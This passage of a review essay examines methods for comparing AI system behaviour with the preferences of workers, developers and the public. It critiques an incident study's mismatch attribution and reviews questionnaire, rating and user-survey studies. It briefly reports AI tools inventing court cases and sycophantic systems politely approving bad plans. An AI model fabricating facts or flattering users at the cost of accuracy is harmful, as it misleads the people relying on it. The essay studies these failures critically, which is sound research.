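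In the third step, GPT-5 answered two questions about an incident. In one incident, a South African legal team used an AI tool that produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. GPT-5 had to say whether the tool had been imaginative when the worker needed it to be practical, and then answer the counterfactual question of whether the incident would still have happened if the tool had not been imaginative. The researchers counted the incident as caused by a mismatch if GPT-5 answered yes to the first question and no to the second, and the surveyed legal workers had preferred a practical system for that task.

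GPT-5 answered such questions for both traits in all twelve pairs, and an incident counted if at least one task had a mismatch.

Two researchers checked GPT-5's work on 100 incidents at each step. In the first step, agreement (measured by kappa) was .79 between the two researchers but only .66 between them and GPT-5. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct GPT-5's mistakes and tested it again on the same 100 incidents, and kappa rose to .85. The same process in the second step raised kappa from .76 to .97. These final figures are probably too high, because instructions written to fix the errors in one set of incidents will usually work better on that set than on a new one. In the third step, GPT-5 reached .90 on the first attempt, but the researchers were marking whether they agreed with answers it had already given, and people may accept a plausible answer that they would not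 have thought of themselves.

### What the percentages count

The study's two main results are that mismatches with workers' wishes caused 83% of workplace incidents, and that 74% of the mismatched tasks could be attributed to developers.

| Result | Number counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 179 incidents with at least one mismatch | 214 workplace incidents that involved a surveyed task |
| 74% | 293 task occurrences attributed to developers | 378 task occurrences with a mismatch |

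The 83% leaves out 72 workplace incidents that matched none of the surveyed tasks. Including them would lower the figure to 63% if none involved a mismatch. The 74% is a share of task occurrences, not of incidents or distinct tasks. A task that appears in twenty incidents can count twenty times, so many similar stories about lawyers and invented cases can weigh heavily in the total. Because the 83% is a share of incidents, multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of incidents that developers caused.

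Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. According to the abstract, the researchers analysed 1,524 incident reports, but this matches no count in the body of the paper. The text gives 1,256 incidents and 6,163 news items in total, of which 286 incidents and 1,387 news items concern the workplace. The 74% is also slightly off, since 293 out of 378 is 78%. These errors don't affect the argument much, but anyone who quotes the main result should say that it is based on 214 incidents.

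A more serious problem is that the paper's two rules for deciding whether workers and developers disagreed can conflict. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues define a mismatch as a gap of more than 0.5 points between the two groups' average ratings of a task. In their example, workers average 2.4, on the practical side of the midpoint of 3, and developers average 4.3, on the imaginative side, so the gap of 1.9 counts as a mismatch. But if workers averaged 1.6 and developers 2.3, the gap of 0.7 would also count as a mismatch, even though both groups wanted a practical system and would agree under the rule in the fourth step. The paper doesn't make clear which rule decided such cases.

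The researchers took the 0.5-point threshold from Ranjit and colleagues, who had applied it to whole sectors and had also required a statistically significant difference. On a single task, the averages can differ by more than 0.5 points by chance because few people rated each task. Every task had at least three workers and an average of eleven or twelve developers. Two workers rating the same task typically differed by about 1 point, and two developers by about 1.3. With three workers and twelve developers, and ratings spread in roughly a bell curve, the two averages would differ by more than 0.5 points about 40% of the time, or on about five of the twelve pairs of traits for every task, even if workers and developers in general wanted the same thing. Requiring the averages to fall on opposite sides of the midpoint would remove some, but not all, of these false disagreements.

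The results show a sign of this problem. Ranjit and colleagues found no sector in which workers and developers clearly disagreed about personalised systems, and reported that the human ratings gave much the same result. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used the same people's ratings, yet they list general rather than personalised systems among the designs on which developers differed most from workers. Looking at tasks one at a time can reveal real differences that sector averages hide, but with so few raters it can also make noise look like disagreement.

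### Whether mismatches cause failures

The database contains only failures, so the study can't compare the failure rates of systems that match workers' wishes with those of systems that don't.

| | Systems | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry 1, mismatched | 830 | 83 | 10% |
| Industry 1, matched | 170 | 17 | 10% |
| Industry 2, mismatched | 200 | 83 | 42% |
| Industry 2, matched | 800 | 17 | 2% |

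In both industries, 83% of the failures involve a mismatch. A mismatch doesn't affect the risk of failure in the first industry, but it makes failure about twenty times as likely in the second. To tell which industry resembles the real world, a researcher would need a sample of systems that worked.

The counterfactual question is meant to avoid this problem by examining the cause of each failure separately. The results then depend entirely on GPT-5's answers, and a news report seldom gives enough information to tell what would have happened with a different system. The two researchers agreed with GPT-5 about the cases they checked, but they were reading the same kind of reports so, as with raters, their agreement shows consistency without establishing that the answers are right.

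The wording of the traits also makes some answers almost inevitable. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the mismatched task occurrences, was a basic system where workers wanted a precise one. "Basic" meant fast and simple even if less perfect, and "precise" meant highly skilled and precise. Nearly any mistake by an AI system can be described as a lack of skill or precision, and most workers want precision in most tasks, so an incident can count as a mismatch simply because the system made a mistake. The next most common mismatches, simple instead of insightful (26.9%) and general instead of personalised (24.1%), are nearly as broad.

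The invented legal cases show the same difficulty. Workers had said whether a system should bring new ideas or follow familiar approaches. A lawyer might choose new ideas, hoping for an unusual argument, and still find a made-up precedent unacceptable. Calling the fabrication "imaginative" treats an error as a matter of taste and suggests that the developer could have prevented it by choosing a different style.

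GPT-5's instructions also encouraged it to find mismatches. They gave the aim as finding out whether the incident involved a mismatch, and each first question already included a statement of what the worker needed. GPT-5 so had to infer the worker's needs from a report of something going wrong. Checking its answers against the survey was a sensible safeguard, but it would have worked better if GPT-5 had first described the system's behaviour without being asked what anyone wanted. A researcher could also include reports of successful uses and see how often GPT-5 found mismatches in them.

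### Whether developers were responsible

The abstract describes the 197 developers as "developers building AI systems for those tasks". They were Americans recruited on Prolific who answered questions about imaginary systems, and nothing suggests that they had built the systems in the incidents. Their preferences are therefore a poor explanation for those systems, especially since some of the incidents happened years before the survey.

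The surveyed developers' answers could still be useful if they thought like the people who built the systems. The two groups might have similar educations and similar assumptions about what makes software good. But the study offers no direct evidence of this, and it would need strong evidence because the fourth step treats the survey answers as if they were records of design decisions. The paper even says that developers "deliberately designed" the unwanted trait.

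Even if the real builders shared the surveyed developers' tastes, those tastes may not have shaped the systems. A company may release a fast, crude system because it is cheap, whatever its engineers prefer. Language models also invent facts even when their developers have tried to stop them. If the surveyed developers preferred an imaginative system for legal research, the rule would attribute invented cases to that preference, though none of the developers asked for them. This is "democracy by coincidence" in reverse, because an unwanted result happens to resemble someone's preference.

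The rule can also clear developers too easily. When workers and the surveyed developers both wanted a precise system, the researchers attributed its failure to other causes. But the system's actual developers may have skipped the testing that would have revealed the problem. An opinion survey can't detect carelessness, because careless developers also say they want precise systems.

Some of the study's best evidence about developers comes from outside the survey and concerns Amazon's Flex delivery service. An automated system decided which drivers to dismiss, with little human review, and penalised them for delays caused by traffic and weather. The researchers quote an engineer who said that people inside Amazon considered the programme a great success whose benefits outweighed the "collateral damage". One engineer's remark can't establish why the system worked as it did, but it is about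 the company and system in question. Interviews with a few people who worked on each product would be more informative than ratings from hundreds who didn't.

The same case raises the question of which stakeholders to survey. The researchers matched it to a human resources task and compared the system with the kind human resources workers wanted, one that explained its decisions and could be challenged. The comparison did not include the views of the drivers, who lost their jobs. The drivers would probably have wanted the same things, but in other cases the worker who uses a system and the person it evaluates may want opposite things. For example, a recruiter may want quick rejections while an applicant wants a second look.

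De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They say the database favours newsworthy harms in the United States, a task is only part of a job or a product, and their counterfactual method can't establish causes as a controlled experiment could. They describe the 0.5-point threshold as a way to connect survey answers on a scale with yes-or-no judgements about incidents. They also recognise that employers and commercial pressures shape what developers do, and often say only that developers "may be responsible". Given these limitations, the abstract's claim that 83% of workplace incidents "stem from" mismatches is much too strong.

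### What the incidents add to the survey

The incidents are more useful as a record of which kinds of failure occur in which jobs. In legal work, GPT-5 judged systems too imaginative in 33 task occurrences, far more often than in other sectors. In human resources, the usual complaint was that a system made quick, final decisions without explaining them. Complaints of that kind became less common over time, while complaints about imaginative systems became more common after 2022, when chatbots that write fluent text came into wide use. These patterns depend on what journalists chose to report, but they are specific enough for a company to act on. A firm that sells legal software could check every citation before a lawyer sees it, and one that sells software for managing staff could let a person overrule the software's decisions.

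Adding data on how the systems behaved also changed which disagreements seemed important. Politeness produced by far the largest gap between workers and developers in the survey, but systems that were too polite accounted for only 0.4% of the mismatched task occurrences. A company with only the survey might have focused mostly on making its systems blunter, and prevented hardly any of the failures in the database.

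De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues warn against concluding that politeness is harmless. Systems that agree with their users at the expense of accuracy have caused serious harm outside work, and these failures can take a long time to surface. An invented court case is easy to expose because the other side's lawyers will look it up, but an employee whose AI system politely approves a bad plan may never learn that the system was at fault, and the failure is unlikely to appear in the news.

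## Comparing an AI system's behaviour with surveyed preferences

News reports of failures reveal little about how an AI system usually behaves. Researchers can compare its behaviour with what people want in three other ways: by asking the model the same survey questions as the public, by having people judge its replies, or by asking users what a deployed system has shown them or done to them.

### Giving a model the public's questionnaire

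Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions that Pew had already asked thousands of Americans. Because Pew records its respondents' age, religion, income and politics, the researchers could compare each model's answers with those of 60 groups as well as the whole sample.

A person picks one answer to each question. For a model, the researchers used the probability it gave to each option as the next piece of text. They treated a model that gave 60% to one option and 40% to another like a group of people who had split 60 to 40. They then measured the gap between the two sets of percentages with the earth mover's distance, also known as the Wasserstein distance, which Lupu and Warner used to compare legislators with citizens. The score for each question is:

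alignment = 1 − distance / (number of answers − 1)

The largest possible distance is the number of answers minus one, so the score runs from 0 to 1. A model's overall score is its average across all questions.

All 60 groups resembled the American public more closely than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models matched the public less closely after training on human ratings than before it, and their answers moved towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. The political lean was small, but the models were far from both sides. The most heavily trained model, text-davinci-003, scored .721 for similarity to liberals and .683 for similarity to conservatives. On a question with four answers, that difference is about a tenth of the step from one answer to the next, while the model was more than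 eight-tenths of a step away from both groups.

The low scores result from how concentrated the model's answers are rather than from its politics. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, while real groups of people are never so united. The invented figures below show how much this lowers the score.

| Answer | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
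| A great deal | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| A fair amount | 40% | 25% | 100% |
| Not much | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Not at all | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| Alignment score | | .87 | .77 |

Model 1, which answers at random, gets the higher alignment score because the score measures how closely a model's answers match the spread of opinion. But a user receives only one reply. On average, a person in the table is 1.2 steps from an answer that model 1 picks at random and 0.7 steps from model 2's answer, so a user might well prefer model 2 despite its lower score. Santurkar and colleagues warned developers not to treat the score as a target, since a model could raise it by matching racist views.

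GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset that Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic released, also in 2023, extended the method to other countries with 2,556 questions from Pew's global surveys and the World Values Survey. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked a model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers became more similar to those of people there, but sometimes reflected stereotypes.

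The researchers scored similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance:

distance = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M))

P is the share of people who chose an answer, Q is the model's probability for it, and M is the average of the two. Σ means adding up over all the answers. The formula ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a country says "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" then has a similarity of 0, the same as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues' formula would give the first model .67 and the second 0. Ignoring the order makes sense when the answers have none, as in a question about which country poses the greatest threat, but it loses information when the answers form a scale.

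### Whether the answers carry over to use

A model's answers to a questionnaire can depend on its layout. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that models tended to pick the option labelled "A" whatever it contained. When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this bias, the answers were close to random. The models then appeared to best represent the groups whose opinions were most evenly divided.

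The same thing may have happened in the earlier study. Santurkar and colleagues published scores for five political groups and five income groups, and ada scored highest of the nine models for every group, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Ada was among the smallest and least capable models in the study. It seems more likely that its answers were spread out like model 1's than that it understood every group best. The researchers repeated their analysis with the options in a different order and found similar results, but this check can't detect the problem, because random answers look the same in any order.

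Later studies raised similar doubts about larger models. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found that models took different positions on a political test when they could reply freely than when they had to choose an option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that changes in format altered models' apparent cultural values, and that a model's position on some values poorly predicted its position on others.

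Refusals are another reason for caution. Developers had trained some of the models in the 2023 study to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet those models declined to answer multiple-choice questions as little as 1 or 2% of the time. A model might set out both sides of the same question in conversation, and Santurkar and colleagues left open whether their results would hold in that setting.

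A member of Congress's survey answers reveal opinions that may guide her votes, whereas a model's answers are only more output, in a format that users rarely ask for. A model's answers are better evidence of its behaviour if the questions resemble real use. Zhang, Milli and colleagues came closer to real use in 2026 by comparing models' written replies to everyday requests with the replies that people chose.

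### Simulated respondents

Researchers might also save money by having models answer questionnaires in place of people. *AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works. In one task, a model had to predict from a person's demographic profile whether their attitude to a given topic was positive, neutral or negative. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time.

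| Model | Correct without examples | Correct with a few examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28% | 31% |

The researchers then trained three small models on large collections of interviews and survey answers. Accuracy clearly improved, to between 55 and 57%, but the models were still wrong for more than four people in ten.

Predicting a group's overall opinions is easier than predicting each person's. With a few examples, the small model Mistral-7B came almost as close to the real distribution of attitudes as it did after the special training (a distance of .302 against .297), but it was right about only 40% of individuals. A simulated survey can therefore produce believable totals even when it is wrong about most respondents. This is risky for anyone studying minorities, and Lin and colleagues found that general-purpose models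 were especially unreliable for underrepresented groups.

More recent models may predict people better, but replacing people with them would still defeat the purpose of a paired survey. Suppose a developer measures a chatbot's behaviour and has the same chatbot play the users. If the simulated users prefer long answers and the chatbot also gives long answers, the two sides will match whatever real users want. The developer can detect the mistake only by asking some real users.

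### People's rankings and OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study in which about 1,000 people judged replies to difficult requests. OpenAI compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English.

Participants did not read the Model Spec. Each of them saw between 5 and 20 requests on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, such as politics or sexual content, and ranked four replies to each. OpenAI says that it had generated three of the replies to reflect different opinions about the best answer, and that the fourth came from GPT-4o, one of its models. (A later account of the same study describes all the replies as simulated viewpoints, so it is uncertain how far any of them represented a model's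 normal behaviour.)

The company then had a model read the Model Spec and rank the same replies according to it. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed with it most on fairness, objectivity and expressing uncertainty, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

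Four replies make six pairs. If the 80% is a share of pairs, participants and the model put nearly five of the six in the same order, compared with three by chance. That corresponds to a kappa of .6. But the Model Spec may not explain all of this agreement. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may rank replies partly by what people tend to like. Having the model rank the replies again without the Model Spec would test this. If agreement fell only from 80% to 78%, the Model Spec would have contributed very little to it.

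A more basic limitation is that the Model Spec states what the company wants, and a model may not follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) examines how well models follow their developers' published rules. But knowing how often the public agrees with the rules and how often a model follows them would still not show how well the model's behaviour matches public preferences. Suppose the public agrees with the rules on 80 of 100 choices between two replies, and a model follows the rules on 80. If the model breaks the rules only where the public agrees with them, its behaviour matches the public's choices in 60 cases. If it breaks them only where the public disagrees with them, it matches in all 100 cases. A researcher therefore has to compare the public's choices with the model's behaviour directly.

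### Scoring replies by the public's criteria

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *CoVal*, using other answers from the same participants. After ranking the replies to a request, participants rated six criteria for a good reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own criteria. After the researchers discarded unusable answers, about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests remained.

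They built two scores from these. The full score uses every criterion. Each one that a reply meets adds its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and the researchers divide the total by the highest total possible. Suppose a request has these three criteria:

| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Points if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence | 8 | 16 | 8 × 2 = 16 |
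| Gives a historical example | 6 | 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Insults poor people | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

The highest possible total is 22. A reply that only gives evidence scores 16/22, or .73. One that also insults poor people scores 6/22, or .27.

The core score uses only about four highly rated criteria per request and measures the share of them that a reply meets. The criteria were chosen so that one reply can meet them all, because participants wanted incompatible things. For example, on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, participants on average approved both of presenting arguments for and against and of taking a clear, one-sided stance. The core score kept the criterion for presenting both sides. The researchers say the score therefore favours the dominant opinion among the participants.

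In a test of the scores, 982 people saw new replies, and 297 of these people had not taken part before. When two replies had different scores, a participant preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. Disagreement among participants limits how high this figure can be. If 65% of people prefer one reply, even a score that always identifies the majority's favourite will match the preferences of only 65% of them. The scores ordered about three-quarters of pairs the same way as the participants' combined ranking.

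Hitzig and colleagues then scored replies from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. All averaged well above 50%, and they concluded that the models largely agreed with the crowd. They add that this means a model generally met two of the four core criteria, a result that users might judge less favourably. Models that reason before replying scored higher than those that reply at once, and an internal version that more often complied with harmful requests scored lowest.

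The scores also depend on who decides whether a reply meets a criterion. In one published example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One criterion was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and GPT-5's chat version received credit for it. Its reply urged kindness and respect, but many people would not call it an affirmation because it left a blank for the family to fill in with its own beliefs.

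This study comes closest of these to measuring congruence for current AI models, because it compares what the public wants with replies from actual models. But it covers requests that OpenAI generated to be contentious, so it can't show how well the models handle requests about things like recipes and spreadsheets, which make up much of ordinary use.

### What users report about a deployed system

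People who already use a system can describe its behaviour towards them. In early 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues recruited Twitter users and collected posts from two versions of each person's timeline. Twitter's algorithm had chosen the posts in one version to attract replies, likes and other engagement, while the other showed the latest posts from accounts the person followed. Each user answered questions about posts from both, including whether they wanted to see them.

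*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025) reports that the algorithm showed users more posts that were angry or hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its selection of political posts.

The comparison works well because both timelines belonged to the same person at the same time. Without the second timeline, a researcher would know only that users disliked some of the posts they saw, which would be true of almost any selection. The survey also measured what the system had shown people rather than what they remembered seeing.

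In *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) asked 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria to recall the extra work they had to do when an AI system didn't suit their circumstances. The percentages are shares of the 385 people whose answers the researchers could classify, and one person could report several problems.

| Kind of problem | Example | Share reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural and linguistic | The system misunderstands a dialect or assumes Western customs | 51.9% |
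| Infrastructural | It needs a fast connection or expensive mobile data | 43.1% |
| Epistemic | It gives false or locally irrelevant information | 33.8% |
| Interaction | It requires special ways of wording requests | 14.0% |

Someone who read only the model's replies would miss many of these problems. An excellent reply may still cost too much to load. The survey also captures problems the model did not cause, such as a poor connection, so it measures how well the whole service fits people's lives, not just how the model behaves.

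Of those who reported false or irrelevant information, 91.5% checked the system's answers, compared with 80.8% of the others. Oyemike and colleagues interpret checking as work that misfit creates. Checking may also partly explain the reports, since people who check more answers will find more mistakes. People with more kinds of problem also consulted more sources, but the correlation was only .147, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in their rankings.

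The survey had no comparison group in a richer country, so it can't show how much worse the fit is in Kenya and Nigeria. It may also understate the problems, because people who found AI too frustrating or expensive to use would not be in a survey of users.

### Clicks and survey answers

Twitter's algorithm and Milli's survey both measured what users wanted, but they gave different results for political posts. Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which are what people choose, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. A system that learns from clicks treats revealed preferences as the better guide.

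That assumption can fail. Suppose a woman writes an angry reply to a post insulting her political party. The algorithm counts the reply as engagement and shows her more insults. She may keep replying for years and still be sincere when she says she would rather not see them.

But survey answers have faults too. The same woman might say she wants more serious reporting on foreign affairs, because she would like to be someone who reads it, and then scroll past every article. A system that relied entirely on her answers could bore her so much that she stopped using it.

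A useful test would let a user choose how the system selects posts and check whether she keeps that setting a month later. Her decision would be a choice rather than a statement, but it would concern the system's overall behaviour, and she would make it after experiencing the results. For a chatbot, a researcher could ask a user to rate advice on the day she receives it and again after she has acted on it. If praise for her business plan gets a high rating at first and a low one later, the first rating was a poor measure of what she wanted.

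Following stated preferences would not solve every problem either. When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts by what users said they wanted, angry and hostile posts became less common, but the new order may also have shown people less from the other political side. Each user might be happier with this timeline, even if the country would be better off if citizens sometimes heard from their opponents.

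### Principles written by the public

All these comparisons measure how well behaviour and preferences match. Measuring influence means changing the preferences that go into a system.

Anthropic came close to this in 2023 with an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. It trained one model on the widely supported principles and compared it with a model trained on the company's own. The two models did about equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias.

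*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this result as a step towards a more democratic way of training AI. It also notes that the process was a kind of majority rule, in which the winning principles govern the model even for users who voted against them.

The experiment is fairly strong evidence that an AI system need not become less capable when the public writes its principles. It is weaker evidence that the public got the behaviour it wanted, because neither a maths test nor a general test of bias can show that. About half the content of the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's, so only the other half could make the two models behave differently. The models also gave similar political answers on Santurkar and colleagues' questionnaire. The public's principles may have had no effect on the model's politics, or the questionnaire may have been too crude to detect one.

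A stronger version would have the participants compare the two models' replies without knowing which was which. It would also train a third model on principles that most participants had rejected. If the principles control behaviour, this model's behaviour should move away from what participants want. Training each model more than once would show how much models trained on the same principles can differ by chance.

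OpenAI's more recent work instead uses the public's views to revise the company's rules. By February 2025, OpenAI had been running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed both model behaviour and proposed rules. In a study that August, a researcher and an automated system each looked for patterns in how participants disagreed with the Model Spec, and proposed changes based on those patterns. Company staff then decided which changes to adopt.

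OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change. The old rule allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new rule allowed political content for a broad audience, kept the same exception, and added that this applied to any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals, to allow more political content tailored to particular people and to allow erotica for consenting adults, though both had considerable support.

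OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants judged each request on its own. Someone who likes a persuasive message written for one voter may not have considered the effect of a campaign sending ten million of them. But the outcome is weak evidence that the public influenced the company. OpenAI distinguishes clarifications, where participants wanted something already in line with its principles, from changes to the principles themselves. The political rule appears to be a clarification. On erotica, according to OwnYourAI, participants wanted what the company already intended to allow eventually, and the company still postponed the change. The clearest sign of influence would be a change of principle that the company had opposed until it saw the survey.

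*Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) objects to participatory projects in general on these grounds, because stakeholders supply opinions but have no power over the final model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in collective alignment as a way to gather public feedback. Such consultation can still influence a company that wants to learn, just as New Mexico's legislators voted differently after receiving survey results they were free to ignore. Anthropic compared a model trained on the public's answers with one trained without them, but neither the 2025 study nor CoVal does so.

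### A hypothetical system with three surveyed groups

No published study appears to have surveyed the developers, raters and users of one AI system and also measured its behaviour, so the following example is hypothetical. The three groups are asked how much a chatbot should explain when a user asks a simple question, on a scale from 1 (only the answer) to 5 (a long explanation). On average, users want 2.0, raters 3.0 and developers 4.0. Judges using the same scale give the chatbot's replies an average of 3.8.

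| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Chatbot and developers | 0.2 |
| Chatbot and raters | 0.8 |
| Chatbot and users | 1.8 |
| Users and raters | 1.0 |
| Raters and developers | 1.0 |
| Users and developers | 2.0 |

The chatbot's behaviour is much closer to what developers want than to what users want. If each group's answers had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the average would be about 0.2 with 100 users and about 0.4 with 25 developers. Chance could not then explain the gap of 1.8 between the chatbot and users, but it might explain the gap of 0.2 between the chatbot and developers.

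At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Developers like long explanations, know that users don't, and told raters to reward them anyway.
- Developers believe that users want long explanations, and wrote the instructions to please them.
- The text on which the chatbot first trained is full of long explanations, and later training barely changed the habit. Developers happen to like the result, or have got used to it.

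The raters' average of 3.0 does not help to choose between them, because it reflects the raters' own taste. If they had been told to reward thorough answers, they might have picked the longer reply every time.

Four further measurements would separate the explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the whole story.

| Measurement | Developers' own wishes | Misreading of users | Training text |
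|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' guess at the users' average | About 2 | About 4 | Either |
| Chatbot's score before training on ratings | Well below 3.8 | Well below 3.8 | About 3.8 |
| Score after developers learn the true average and may rewrite the instructions | About 3.8 | Nearer 2 | About 3.8 |
| Score after retraining with instructions to aim for 2 | Nearer 2 | Nearer 2 | About 3.8 |

The developers' guess is the easiest to collect, since it takes one extra survey question, but also the easiest to misinterpret. Developers who like long explanations may assume that users do too, just as congressional staff assumed that constituents shared their opinions. These developers would then guess 4 even if their own taste drove the design. Telling developers the true average is a better test, because it corrects their mistake without changing their taste.

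The chatbot's behaviour could easily depend on both the raters' instructions and other parts of its training. Suppose the company trains two copies that differ only in the raters' instructions, one with a target of 4 and the other with a target of 2, and the copies score 3.8 and 3.4. The slope is (3.8 − 3.4)/(4 − 2), or 0.2, so moving the target by one point moves the behaviour by a fifth of a point. Developers who wanted to satisfy users would therefore also have to change something else, perhaps the training text.

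None of this yet measures users' influence, since only the developers' instructions have changed. To measure that, the company could survey users about 40 traits, such as length of explanation, and give developers the results for 20 chosen at random. If the next version of the chatbot moves further towards users' preferences on those 20 traits than on the other 20, the users' answers made the difference. As in New Mexico, the effect could spill over. Developers who learn that users dislike long explanations may guess that they also dislike long introductions, and shorten both.
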